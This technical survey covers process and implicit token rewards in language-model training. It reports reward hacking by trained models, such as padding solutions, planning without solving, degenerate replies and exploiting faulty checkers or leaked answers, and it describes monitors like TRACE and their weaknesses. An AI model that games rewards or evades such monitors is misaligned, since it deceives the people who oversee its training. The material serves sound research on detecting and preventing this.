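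### A teacher with the same data

RTO's token scores come from the same kind of preference data used to train an ordinary reward model, and PRIME's come from the outcome labels that its policy also trains on. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (Chen, Wang and Yan, 2026) examines what a student can gain from a teacher with the same starting point and the same data.

Their method, ERPD, collects 16 attempts at each of 1,000 mathematics problems. A copy of the model trains on this fixed batch for many steps, with only a weak penalty for leaving its starting point, and becomes the teacher. The student then starts again from the original model and trains briefly on the same attempts. Each token's weight is a standardised version of

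log (π_teacher / π_start)

This is the implicit token score without beta, used as an advantage and not added up over later tokens.

The table gives average accuracy on five competition benchmarks for two small reasoning models. The cross-entropy teacher uses Yuan and colleagues' loss, and SAPO is a policy-gradient method that limits large updates gradually.

| Starting model | Before training | Teacher's loss | Teacher | Student |
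|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.5% | Cross-entropy | 72.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.5% | SAPO | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| Nanbeige4-3B | 72.5% | Cross-entropy | 76.7% | 77.7% |
| Nanbeige4-3B | 72.5% | SAPO | 76.2% | 77.5% |

The student slightly outperforms its teacher in all four rows, although it sees no new outcomes. One possible reason is that it goes further in the teacher's direction. If the student maximised the average log-ratio minus τ times its KL divergence from the starting model, its optimal next-token probabilities would be proportional to

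π_start × (π_teacher / π_start)^(1/τ)

With τ = 1, the student would copy the teacher. With τ = 0.5, it would overshoot. If the starting model chose the better of two tokens 20% of the time and the teacher 40%, the student would choose it 64% of the time. (ERPD limits the update by clipping instead of this penalty, so the formula is only a guide.)

An experiment on Qwen3-4B fits this explanation. A cautious teacher scored 61.0% on one benchmark, and its student reached 65.1%. When the researchers replaced the starting model in the log-ratio with the student's current probabilities, the signal faded as the student approached the teacher, and the student stayed at about 61%. Loosening the teacher's own penalty raised the teacher to 67.6%, and its student no longer surpassed it. The cautious teacher had left some of the information in the batch unused, and its student recovered part of it. (The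 researchers also used this benchmark to choose their settings, so the exact scores may be optimistic.)

A more consistent benefit was that the students stayed closer to the starting model. In the first of several rounds on Qwen3-4B, the student made about half of the teacher's gain with a quarter of its KL divergence from that model. Over three rounds, each with a fresh batch of attempts, the students rose from 67.9% to 76.4% on three benchmarks. Continuing to train a teacher directly on a second batch raised it only from 73.8% to 74.0%. The new attempts supplied new information, and the students learned more from it than the teacher did.

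On Nanbeige4-3B, one round of ERPD reached 73.3% on a single benchmark in about 20 hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which generates new attempts for every update, peaked at 68.5% after 21 hours. A model can therefore learn faster with scores that add no information about outcomes, because ordinary training uses the information it already has inefficiently.

A teacher with low accuracy can still be useful. The researchers trained one Qwen3-4B teacher so aggressively that its average accuracy fell from 68.5% to 36.4%. They then trained a student using the log-ratio of this teacher to an earlier checkpoint from the same run, by which point training had already made correct solutions less likely. The student reached 71.1%. The choice of the earlier checkpoint mattered a good deal. On the benchmark used for tuning, where the original model scored 56.0%, one pair of checkpoints produced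 a student that scored 64.3% and another produced one that scored 53.1%.

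## How does misreading the score lead to reward hacking?

A score that works well for choosing among finished solutions can still be a bad training signal. Choosing uses each score once, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model towards any behaviour that raises the total, including behaviour the scorer's designers didn't anticipate. Which behaviours raise the total depends on what the scores measure and how training combines them.

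### Adding up scores that are not rewards

Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to every step. If training treats these scores as rewards, a three-step solution earns 2.7 and a ten-step solution earns 9.0, although the model rates both equally. If training instead rewards each step's change in score, and the prompt scores 0.5, both solutions earn 0.4 because the steps after the first don't change the score.

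Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested both approaches in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained their scorer on Math-Shepherd's hard labels, which record whether any of eight continuations reached the right answer. They then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct using PPO, with a reward of 5 points for a correct answer plus the step scores.

When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the model learned to pad its solutions. One solution opened with steps like "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later had steps containing only "ready" or "nothing", which scored about 0.13 each. Any positive score raises the total, so forty of these low-scoring steps add more reward than a correct answer. This solution's total reached 146.

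| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus the sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer plus differences between adjacent scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answer plus differences between capped scores | 31.4% |

The third row shows the model after one pass through the data, because it got even worse later. The other trained models had five passes.

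Gao and colleagues subtract the next step's score from the current one, which is the reverse of potential-based shaping. Adding these differences from any step to the end leaves only that step's own score, so later padding can't increase its weight. This resembles weighting a step by its own Q-value, which is legitimate. The cap subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero, so good steps earn nothing and bad ones lose points. Both changes prevented the collapse, but they improved on rewarding correct answers alone by less than 1 point.

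Padding works because this scorer never gives a negative score. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found another hack with a scorer that can give negative scores. They trained the scorer on the human step labels in PRM800K, then used it to train three Qwen2.5 models. In the attempt below, the first three steps plan and the other six try to solve the problem. Negative scores mark the steps that the scorer classifies as wrong.

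| Step | Score | Weight if later scores are added | Weight under the minimum-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

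Adding up the scores makes the planning steps more likely and all the solving steps, including the correct ones, less likely. As a result, the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

Cheng and colleagues' alternative, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. The training objective is the average of min(r₁, …, rₙ), where rᵢ is the score of step i. To implement it, they replace each score with

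rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ / T)

and leave the rest of the training code unchanged. The sum runs over all the steps, and T controls how strongly the worst step dominates. When T is close to zero, only the worst step keeps its score, so every step up to and including it gets that score as its weight and later steps get zero. The last column of the table uses T = 1, and the experiments used 0.1.

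An extra step can never raise a minimum, so padding a response no longer increases its reward. The minimum-based runs stayed stable for over 200 training steps. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Step scores only | Correct answers only | Step scores, plus correct answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
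| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training on step scores alone did about as well as checking every answer, and reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. Adding verified answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems improved all three models. The gains were spread fairly evenly across benchmarks on two of the models, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, AMC23. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the last three columns for that model are within 0.7 points of one another.

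These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show what happened later. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run with step scores alone began to fail at training step 270, when its step-score reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Every run without verified answers eventually failed like this. The models replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The scorer processes text from left to right, with no information that nothing will follow, so it gives these openings high scores. Taking the minimum of the step scores may also encourage brevity, since removing a step can raise the minimum.

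Another version of PURE subtracted the average step score from every step. This penalised solutions with more steps more heavily, so it produced solutions with a single enormous step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by subtracting a baseline from each token instead.

Verified answers reduced the hacking but didn't always keep training from collapsing. With the weight of the step scores doubled, training on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed within five updates of the answer checker first accepting long, repetitive solutions as correct.

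Adding up step scores is appropriate only if each score is an amount gained at that step. PURE's scorer instead estimates whether each step is correct, so its collapse didn't come from mistaking a value for a reward. Gao and colleagues' scorer is closer to a value, which is a forecast of success rather than an amount gained, and adding up its scores failed too.

Averaging the scores leaves a different loophole, because the model chooses how to divide its solution into steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), one version of the reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps. If one step out of four is wrong, the share is 75%, but splitting the three correct steps into nine raises it to 90%. The model broke simple operations into many tiny steps. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model put whole solutions into one step. Repetition can also inflate scores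 for similarity. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned rewards for critiques resembling human ones ended up repeating the same critique, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

A video-editing agent shows that a process reward can do harm even when training doesn't sum it over turns. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. One language model scored each turn, and a different one helped to grade the finished work. Each turn's weight was the standardised outcome reward plus λ times the turn's own score, standardised against the same turn in other attempts. The weight didn't include later turns' scores.

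With λ fixed at 0.5, the outcome reward fell after update 30 while the process reward kept rising. The next table gives results on tasks from films outside the training data.

| Training | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, λ fixed | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, λ reduced to zero over updates 20–30 | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

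The agent kept inspecting footage and often ran out of turns before delivering anything. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent first learned useful habits from the process reward, such as looking at the images, and later overdid them. An accurate Q-value for each further inspection would have reflected the risk of never finishing. The judge's scores apparently did not, so they worked best as temporary guidance. The benefit came mostly from the longest kind of task, where the score was 0.293 with a decaying λ and 0.201 with the outcome reward alone.

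### Paying for means as if they were ends

When annotators look ahead, the learned reward can contain some value. Marklund and colleagues use a three-state environment to show that a small amount of value can do serious damage.

- In the common state the reward is 0. The action "move" reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent stays put.
- The instrumental goal costs 1 per step. From there, "move" always leads to the terminal goal.
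- The terminal goal pays M, and then the agent returns to the common state.

The agent can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal. The task never ends, and the aim is to maximise the average reward per step.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible. A state's value here is how much more the optimal policy eventually earns starting in that state than starting in the common state. The last column mixes 90% reward with 10% value.

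| State | Reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

Under the mixed reward, always moving earns about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.96. An agent that maximises the mixed reward therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Staying becomes the best policy under the mixed reward once value makes up a little over 6% of the mixture.

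The instrumental goal is valuable only because the terminal goal comes next, but the agent collects that value on every step without ever moving on to the terminal goal. Theorem 1 generalises the example by showing that, however small the share of value in the mixture, the best policy for the mixture earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Theorem 3 applies this to the case described earlier, in which the learned reward is the optimal value function plus a constant. The best policy for that reward earns −1 per step whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²), which is only about 1.01 when ε = 1/100.

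This is consistent with the result of Knox and colleagues that an exact optimal advantage is harmless as a reward, because an advantage contains the change in value rather than the value itself. Moving from the common state to the instrumental goal changes the value by +18.6, the next move by +1.2, and the return to the common state by −19.8. These changes add up to zero, so rewarding them adds nothing over a full cycle. Staying at the instrumental goal leaves the value unchanged and still incurs a penalty of 1 per step.

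Potential-based shaping allows a reward for the change in value but not for its level. In an endless task, the optimal advantage also subtracts the average reward of 0.19 from each step:

| Action | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|
| Move from the common state | 0 |
| Stay in the common state | −0.19 |
| Move from the instrumental goal | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1.19 |

The return from the terminal goal also has an advantage of 0, so an agent that maximises these numbers always moves.

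Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable: states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some state with high value but low reward is easy to revisit. They find both in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play Atari games from a learned reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb past a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level. It received learned reward for being at the top of the ladder, and it stayed there indefinitely.

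Their hypothetical case closer to chatbots is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Professionals comparing transcripts would favour ones in which the patient resists a compulsion for a minute, because that is a step towards recovery. A system rewarded for each such minute could keep repeating the exercise, since a cured patient would no longer need it.

Giving the bonus for each milestone only once would stop the accumulation, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which course of action is best. For example, a bonus of 3 for a milestone makes a route worth 9 score higher than a route worth 10 that skips the milestone. With shaping, a potential that rises at the milestone has to fall again by the end, which cancels the bonus.

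### When the estimated advantage is wrong

In practice, developers have only an estimate of the advantage. The estimate for the best action in a state may be 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 0, and these errors add up when developers use the estimate as a reward.

Knox and colleagues explain the consequences using loops, which are paths that return to their starting state, and assume that rewards aren't discounted. If some loop has a positive total reward, the agent can collect unlimited reward by circling forever, so it avoids finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, continuing forever accumulates unlimited negative reward, so the agent heads for an ending even if the task ought to continue. In 1,080 runs on small grids, the sign of the best loop's total was highly predictive of when using the estimated advantage as a reward gave different results from choosing the action with the highest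 estimated advantage. Knox and colleagues could not say what determines the sign, so a developer doesn't know in advance which bias to expect.

Comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine the overall level of the scores, so the researchers let some clips run past the end of the task, where every step is known to earn 0. Comparing these clips with ordinary ones pulls the highest advantage in each state towards 0. This didn't remove the bias completely, but on the grids it greatly improved agents that used the estimate as a reward. It had no noticeable effect on agents that chose the action with the highest advantage.

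DPO's token scores are soft advantages. They can't all be too high at a given prefix, because next-token probabilities must add up to 1, but the highest is above 0 wherever the trained model differs from its reference. Suppose the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 50% at every position, and the trained model makes it 60% and 40%. With beta at 1, the favoured token scores ln 1.2, or about 0.18. If these scores are used as rewards, a policy that always writes this token collects about 18 points in 100 tokens and 36 in 200.

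The original penalty removes this incentive. Always choosing the favoured token incurs a penalty of 0.69 per token, and the best possible average total is 0 at any length. The trained model achieves this total. With a weaker penalty, the best average total is positive and can grow with length. Someone who reuses token scores as rewards should therefore check that the new penalty is at least as strong as the original.

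Ordinary DPO has no such second stage, but it can still optimise too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for explicit reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's judgements, optimised against the second model, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, they modelled the gold score as d × (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are constants. When a and b are positive, the gold score rises and then falls as d increases.

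In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved away from their reference, and the formula for explicit reward models fitted this curve well. With weak penalties, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse soonest, and IPO was the least affected method. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

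With DPO, this is hard to detect from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking preference pairs had no discernible relation to the win rate.

There is also no fixed score for the model to exploit, since every update changes the policy and the implicit reward together. Rafailov and colleagues blame the preference data, which leave the probabilities of most responses unconstrained. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. If the reference model gives all three the same probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely. A policy that writes each of those two half the time minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always writes the third, which nobody compared with the others.

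They then trained a small network on a decision tree with a single preference between two paths. All three methods made both of those paths less likely and moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data. With a separate reward model, a wrong score for an unseen response does no harm until the policy generates that response, whereas in DPO a high score for an unseen response means the model has already become more likely to write it.

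### Which results carry over to text?

A single response contains no loops, because every new token produces a new prefix. Theorems 1 and 3 therefore don't apply directly, and neither does Knox and colleagues' analysis of loops. But a scorer may give nearly the same score to a solution before and after a meaningless step, so the model can collect that score again by adding such steps, up to the length limit. The padded solutions in Gao and colleagues' paper correspond to staying at the instrumental goal.

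The guarantee for potential-based shaping carries over, and each prefix can have its own potential. *Length Value Model* (2026) adds the condition that the potential must stay fixed while the policy trains. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply directly to methods that update the scorer alongside the policy, such as PRIME.

An agent that uses tools can return its workspace to an earlier state, even though its transcript never repeats. For example, it can delete a file and write it again, or break a program and repair it. If it earned a reward of 0.5 for every turn on which the work was half finished, it would maximize its total reward by leaving the work half finished.

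*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rewarding changes in progress. It generates each task from a hidden, complete solution, so a program can compare the workspace with the correct intermediate results after every turn. This comparison gives a progress potential Φ between 0 and 1, with no learned scorer involved. The reward for a turn is the change in Φ, which is negative if the agent destroys finished work, so an agent that undoes a step and repeats it gains nothing overall. Before a task enters the training set, 14 attempts to game it must all score 0.

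The total for an attempt is 1 if it passes the final check, plus 0.25 × Φ for the final workspace. Strict shaping would reset the potential to zero at the end, leaving only the pass or fail result. Hu and colleagues keep the Φ term because their training method, GRPO, compares the totals of several attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups, and strict shaping would leave those attempts tied at 0.

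Keeping the final potential changes the goal, even though any attempt that passes earns 1.25 and no failed attempt earns more than 0.25. The agent has to choose a strategy before the outcome is known, so the average reward matters. Suppose one strategy passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress, while another never passes but always reaches Φ = 0.8. The first averages 0.125 and the second 0.2, so training would favour the strategy that never finishes the task.

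## What can these scores tell someone monitoring a model?

A rule for when to raise an alarm can work with one kind of score and fail with another. A value is a prediction of success, an advantage measures how much a step changed that prediction, and a correctness score rates the step itself, regardless of what follows.

### One flawed solution, three alarms

Suppose a model is asked for the total when a school buys 12 boxes of 15 pens at $2 a pen, with a 10% discount. The right total is $324. Suppose also that the model has a 0.70 chance of reaching it from the prompt. A step counts as correct if it follows from the steps before it.

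| What the model writes | Value after the step | Advantage | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: "First find the number of pens." | 0.70 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Step 2: "12 × 15 = 170." | 0.15 | −0.55 | 0.03 |
| Step 3: "170 × 2 = 340." | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Step 4: "10% of 340 is 34." | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| Answer: "$306" | 0 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

A threshold alarm suits the value. If it is set to go off below 0.3, it does so at step 2 and stays on, which helps someone decide whether to stop the attempt or start again. An alarm for large drops suits the advantage, and it goes off only at step 2. The advantage then returns to about zero because the later steps do little further damage, so an advantage near zero doesn't mean that the solution is sound. The minimum, here 0.03, best summarizes the correctness score because one bad step is enough to spoil the reasoning.

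If the model rechecks its multiplication after step 4 and the value rises to 0.95, the threshold alarm switches off, but the minimum correctness score is still 0.03. The alarm should switch off if only the final answer matters, but stay on if someone is going to rely on the reasoning. Taking the minimum of the values would wrongly reject the repaired attempt, and looking only at the last correctness score would miss the error in the original attempt.

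Each rule also has its own weakness. A value threshold goes off immediately on any problem the model seldom solves. A drop alarm misses a slow decline, such as twenty steps that each lower the chance of success by 0.03. The running sum of the advantages would catch this decline, but it stays low after a mistake. That may be why, in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, it was worse at locating errors than separate step scores.

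Monitoring a solution by its lowest step score produces more false alarms as solutions get longer. If each good step has a 1% chance of wrongly getting a low score, independently of the other steps, a flawless 50-step solution has a 39% chance of setting off the alarm.

### What a log-ratio leaves out

Implicit rewards also have no common zero across prompts, because they leave out each prompt's soft value. A single threshold could therefore flag a good answer to one prompt and pass a bad answer to another. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this problem, but the top-ranked response will still be bad if they all are.

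The score also depends on the reference model. Suppose the trained model gives a phrase a probability of 1%. With beta at 1, the phrase scores +2.3 if the reference model gives it 0.1%, and −1.6 if the reference model gives it 5%. If both models give a false claim the same probability, it scores 0. A log-ratio measures only the difference between the two models, so it is a poor way to look for faults that were there before training.

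Razin and colleagues' paraphrase test showed that harmless rewording can also lower the score. A monitor could therefore flag an acceptable answer because of its wording.

### Why the training curves fall

During DPO training, the average implicit reward often falls for both preferred and rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the average over the reference model's own text is −beta times a KL divergence, so it has to fall once the trained model differs from its reference. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, training changes this to 90% and 10%, and beta is 1. The answers then score ln 1.8 = 0.59 and ln 0.2 = −1.61. Their average under the reference model is −0.51, even if training favoured the better answer.

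If developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, the average score of those responses should fall too, and the lost probability has to go to responses outside the training data. The algebra doesn't determine whether these other responses are good.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a fall in the probability of preferred responses can be harmful. The paper calls this fall likelihood displacement when it happens while the training loss improves. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

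The simplest experiments trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Similar results appeared without the initial fine-tuning on preferred responses, so that fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

In this one-word setting, the training step raises the log-probability of any other word z by an amount that grows with

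W_z · (W_preferred − W_rejected)

where W is the vector that the model uses to compute a word's logit. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share. The direction that remains may have little to do with refusal or disagreement, and the vector for "Yes" can happen to point the same way.

The same problem appeared in safety training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe request from two chat models that already refused most of them. They labelled refusals as preferred and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. DPO training on these pairs should have increased refusals, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts.

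The training loss gave no warning, because it kept improving. A better warning came from the similarity of the paired responses. Let H₊ and H₋ be the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The researchers' CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity) is

H₊ · H₋ − |H₊|²

When models were trained on groups of 512 general chat preference pairs, the preferred responses fell more in probability in groups with higher CHES scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the fall. In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the loss of refusals.

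Razin and colleagues note that DPO generally works well for instruction following, which suggests displacement is often benign in that setting. A falling curve for preferred responses is therefore a reason to check what the model now writes, but it isn't evidence of harm by itself.

The implicit reward, averaged over the trained model's own responses, is beta times the KL divergence of the trained model from its reference, which is never negative. This average measures how far the model has moved from its reference, not whether it moved in a good direction, so a rising curve isn't evidence of improvement either. In the example with two answers, the average is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about +0.37. It would also be +0.37 if training had favoured the worse answer by the same amount.

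In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained one model on mathematics problems with leaked answers and another on the same task without them. The KL penalty rose in much the same way for both, although only the first had learned to copy the answers. The length of the models' reasoning didn't reveal the copying either.

### Success that comes too early

Wang, Joshi and colleagues did find a signal that separated the two models. Their method, TRACE, cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately. It averages the training reward of the answers at each point to see how much of the reasoning the model needed. An honest solver usually needs most of its reasoning to get the reward, whereas a model that copies a leaked answer can get it almost at once. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against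 the share of reasoning used.

Each point on the curve is the value of a policy that stops reasoning and answers. The ordinary value would be less useful here because a strong model that honestly solves 95% of problems has a value near 0.95 from the start, much like a model that cheats. Making the model answer early separates the two. The alarm goes off when the early values are too high, which is the opposite of the usual threshold. Its threshold is the average TRACE score of the model before reinforcement learning.

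They tested TRACE on mathematics and programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. In some tasks the prompt contained the answer, which was disguised as a problem number in the mathematics tasks. In others the checker was faulty and accepted any negative number or any program containing the word "else". To determine which responses were hacks, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or repaired the checker, and recorded whether the model still succeeded.

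For comparison, a much larger language model read the reasoning for signs of cheating. With leaked answers and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on mathematics, against about 0.7 for the larger model. On programming, TRACE reached 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. TRACE's F1 on mathematics also exceeded 0.8 when only a quarter or half of the training problems had a loophole.

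This is strong evidence that a value curve can reveal simple shortcuts, including ones absent from the written reasoning. The method needs no examples of hacking. A language model that compared high-scoring and low-scoring responses correctly identified the disguised problem number as the loophole. But early success is a sign of cheating only if the task requires reasoning. A model can also get a high score by guessing the answer to a multiple-choice question at once, or by continuing to write after it has solved an easy problem. The threshold is also less sensitive if the original model already exploits some of the loopholes.

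Other detectors use the model's internal activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on data containing different shares of reward hacking. Its activation-based monitor generally gave higher probabilities of hacking as that share rose. For models trained on at least some hacking, the monitor's F1 was between 0.76 and 0.96 when measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, which may themselves miss some hacks. The monitor estimates the probability of hacking directly, so the result doesn't show that the models represent a value or a reward internally.

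*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) instead uses the reward model's internal states. One model searches for responses that get undeserved rewards, and an auditor learns to recognise them from those states. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious responses during training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) takes a different approach. It trains models to believe that what their grader rewards differs from what their users want, then measures how strongly they favour what the grader rewards. Across four coding-style evaluations, models trained to hack rewards generally favoured it more than their unmodified versions did. The researchers suggest that this difference could give an early warning during training, but they haven't yet validated that use.

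None of these detectors uses DPO's token scores. Few studies have directly tested those scores as alarms. The main evidence comes from tests of whether they can find errors in mathematics, and they did poorly.

### Reconstructing what training rewarded

Someone monitoring a model can use inverse reinforcement learning to ask what reward would explain a tuned model's behaviour, which is a broader question than whether a response is a hack. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had tuned to write less toxic text. They paired non-toxic outputs from the tuned model with toxic outputs from the original, then trained a linear layer on the original model's internal states to score the non-toxic ones higher.

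The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, so the models' internal states contain enough information to recognise toxicity. These results are weaker evidence that the method can uncover an unknown training goal, because the researchers chose pairs that differed in toxicity.

New models trained with the recovered rewards produced toxic text about as often as those trained with the original reward. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's chance of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.7% with the original reward and to 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.2% and 22.3%, respectively. The match is informative for the smaller model but much less so for the larger one, because the original reward barely changed the larger model's behaviour.

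Many different rewards fitted about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of training, and eight of those with an F1 above 0.80 gave quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits a task, but it is a weakness for someone who wants to know what training actually rewarded.

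Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the log-ratio more directly. For each prompt, they mix one response from the tuned model with four from the original model and train a separate network to pick out the tuned model's response. The network gives response i a score R_i and a probability of

exp(R_i) / Σ exp(R_j)

of being the one from the tuned model. The best possible score is log (π_tuned / π_original) plus a constant for each prompt, which is the implicit reward without beta. The network learns this from samples, so the method works even if the models' probabilities aren't available.

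The reconstruction was tested on Llama-2-7B tuned with five known reward models. The reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals and ranked 84% to 88% of pairs the same way. GPT-4 preferred new models trained on the reconstructed rewards to the original tuned models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The reconstruction therefore captures most of what the tuned models learned from these reward models, but some of the disagreements could involve responses that a monitor needs to catch.

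The next stage breaks each score into parts that people can inspect. It passes the scoring network's last internal state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the state using a few features from a large learned set. Because the final layer is linear, each feature adds its own amount to the score. Beigi and colleagues then flag features that raise the scores of known hacked responses by at least two standard deviations more than their normal contribution. For a model that had learned to write long answers, the flagged features included restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

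The table shows how well the total contribution of the flagged features separated hacked responses from others. The numbers are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Type of hacking | Original reward score | Simple rule, such as length | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimising a stand-in for a known reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Writing overly long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
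| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The flagged features did best on all three, but choosing them requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking in question. An ordinary classifier trained on the same examples would have been a stricter baseline. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing examples makes the method less suited to unanticipated forms of hacking.
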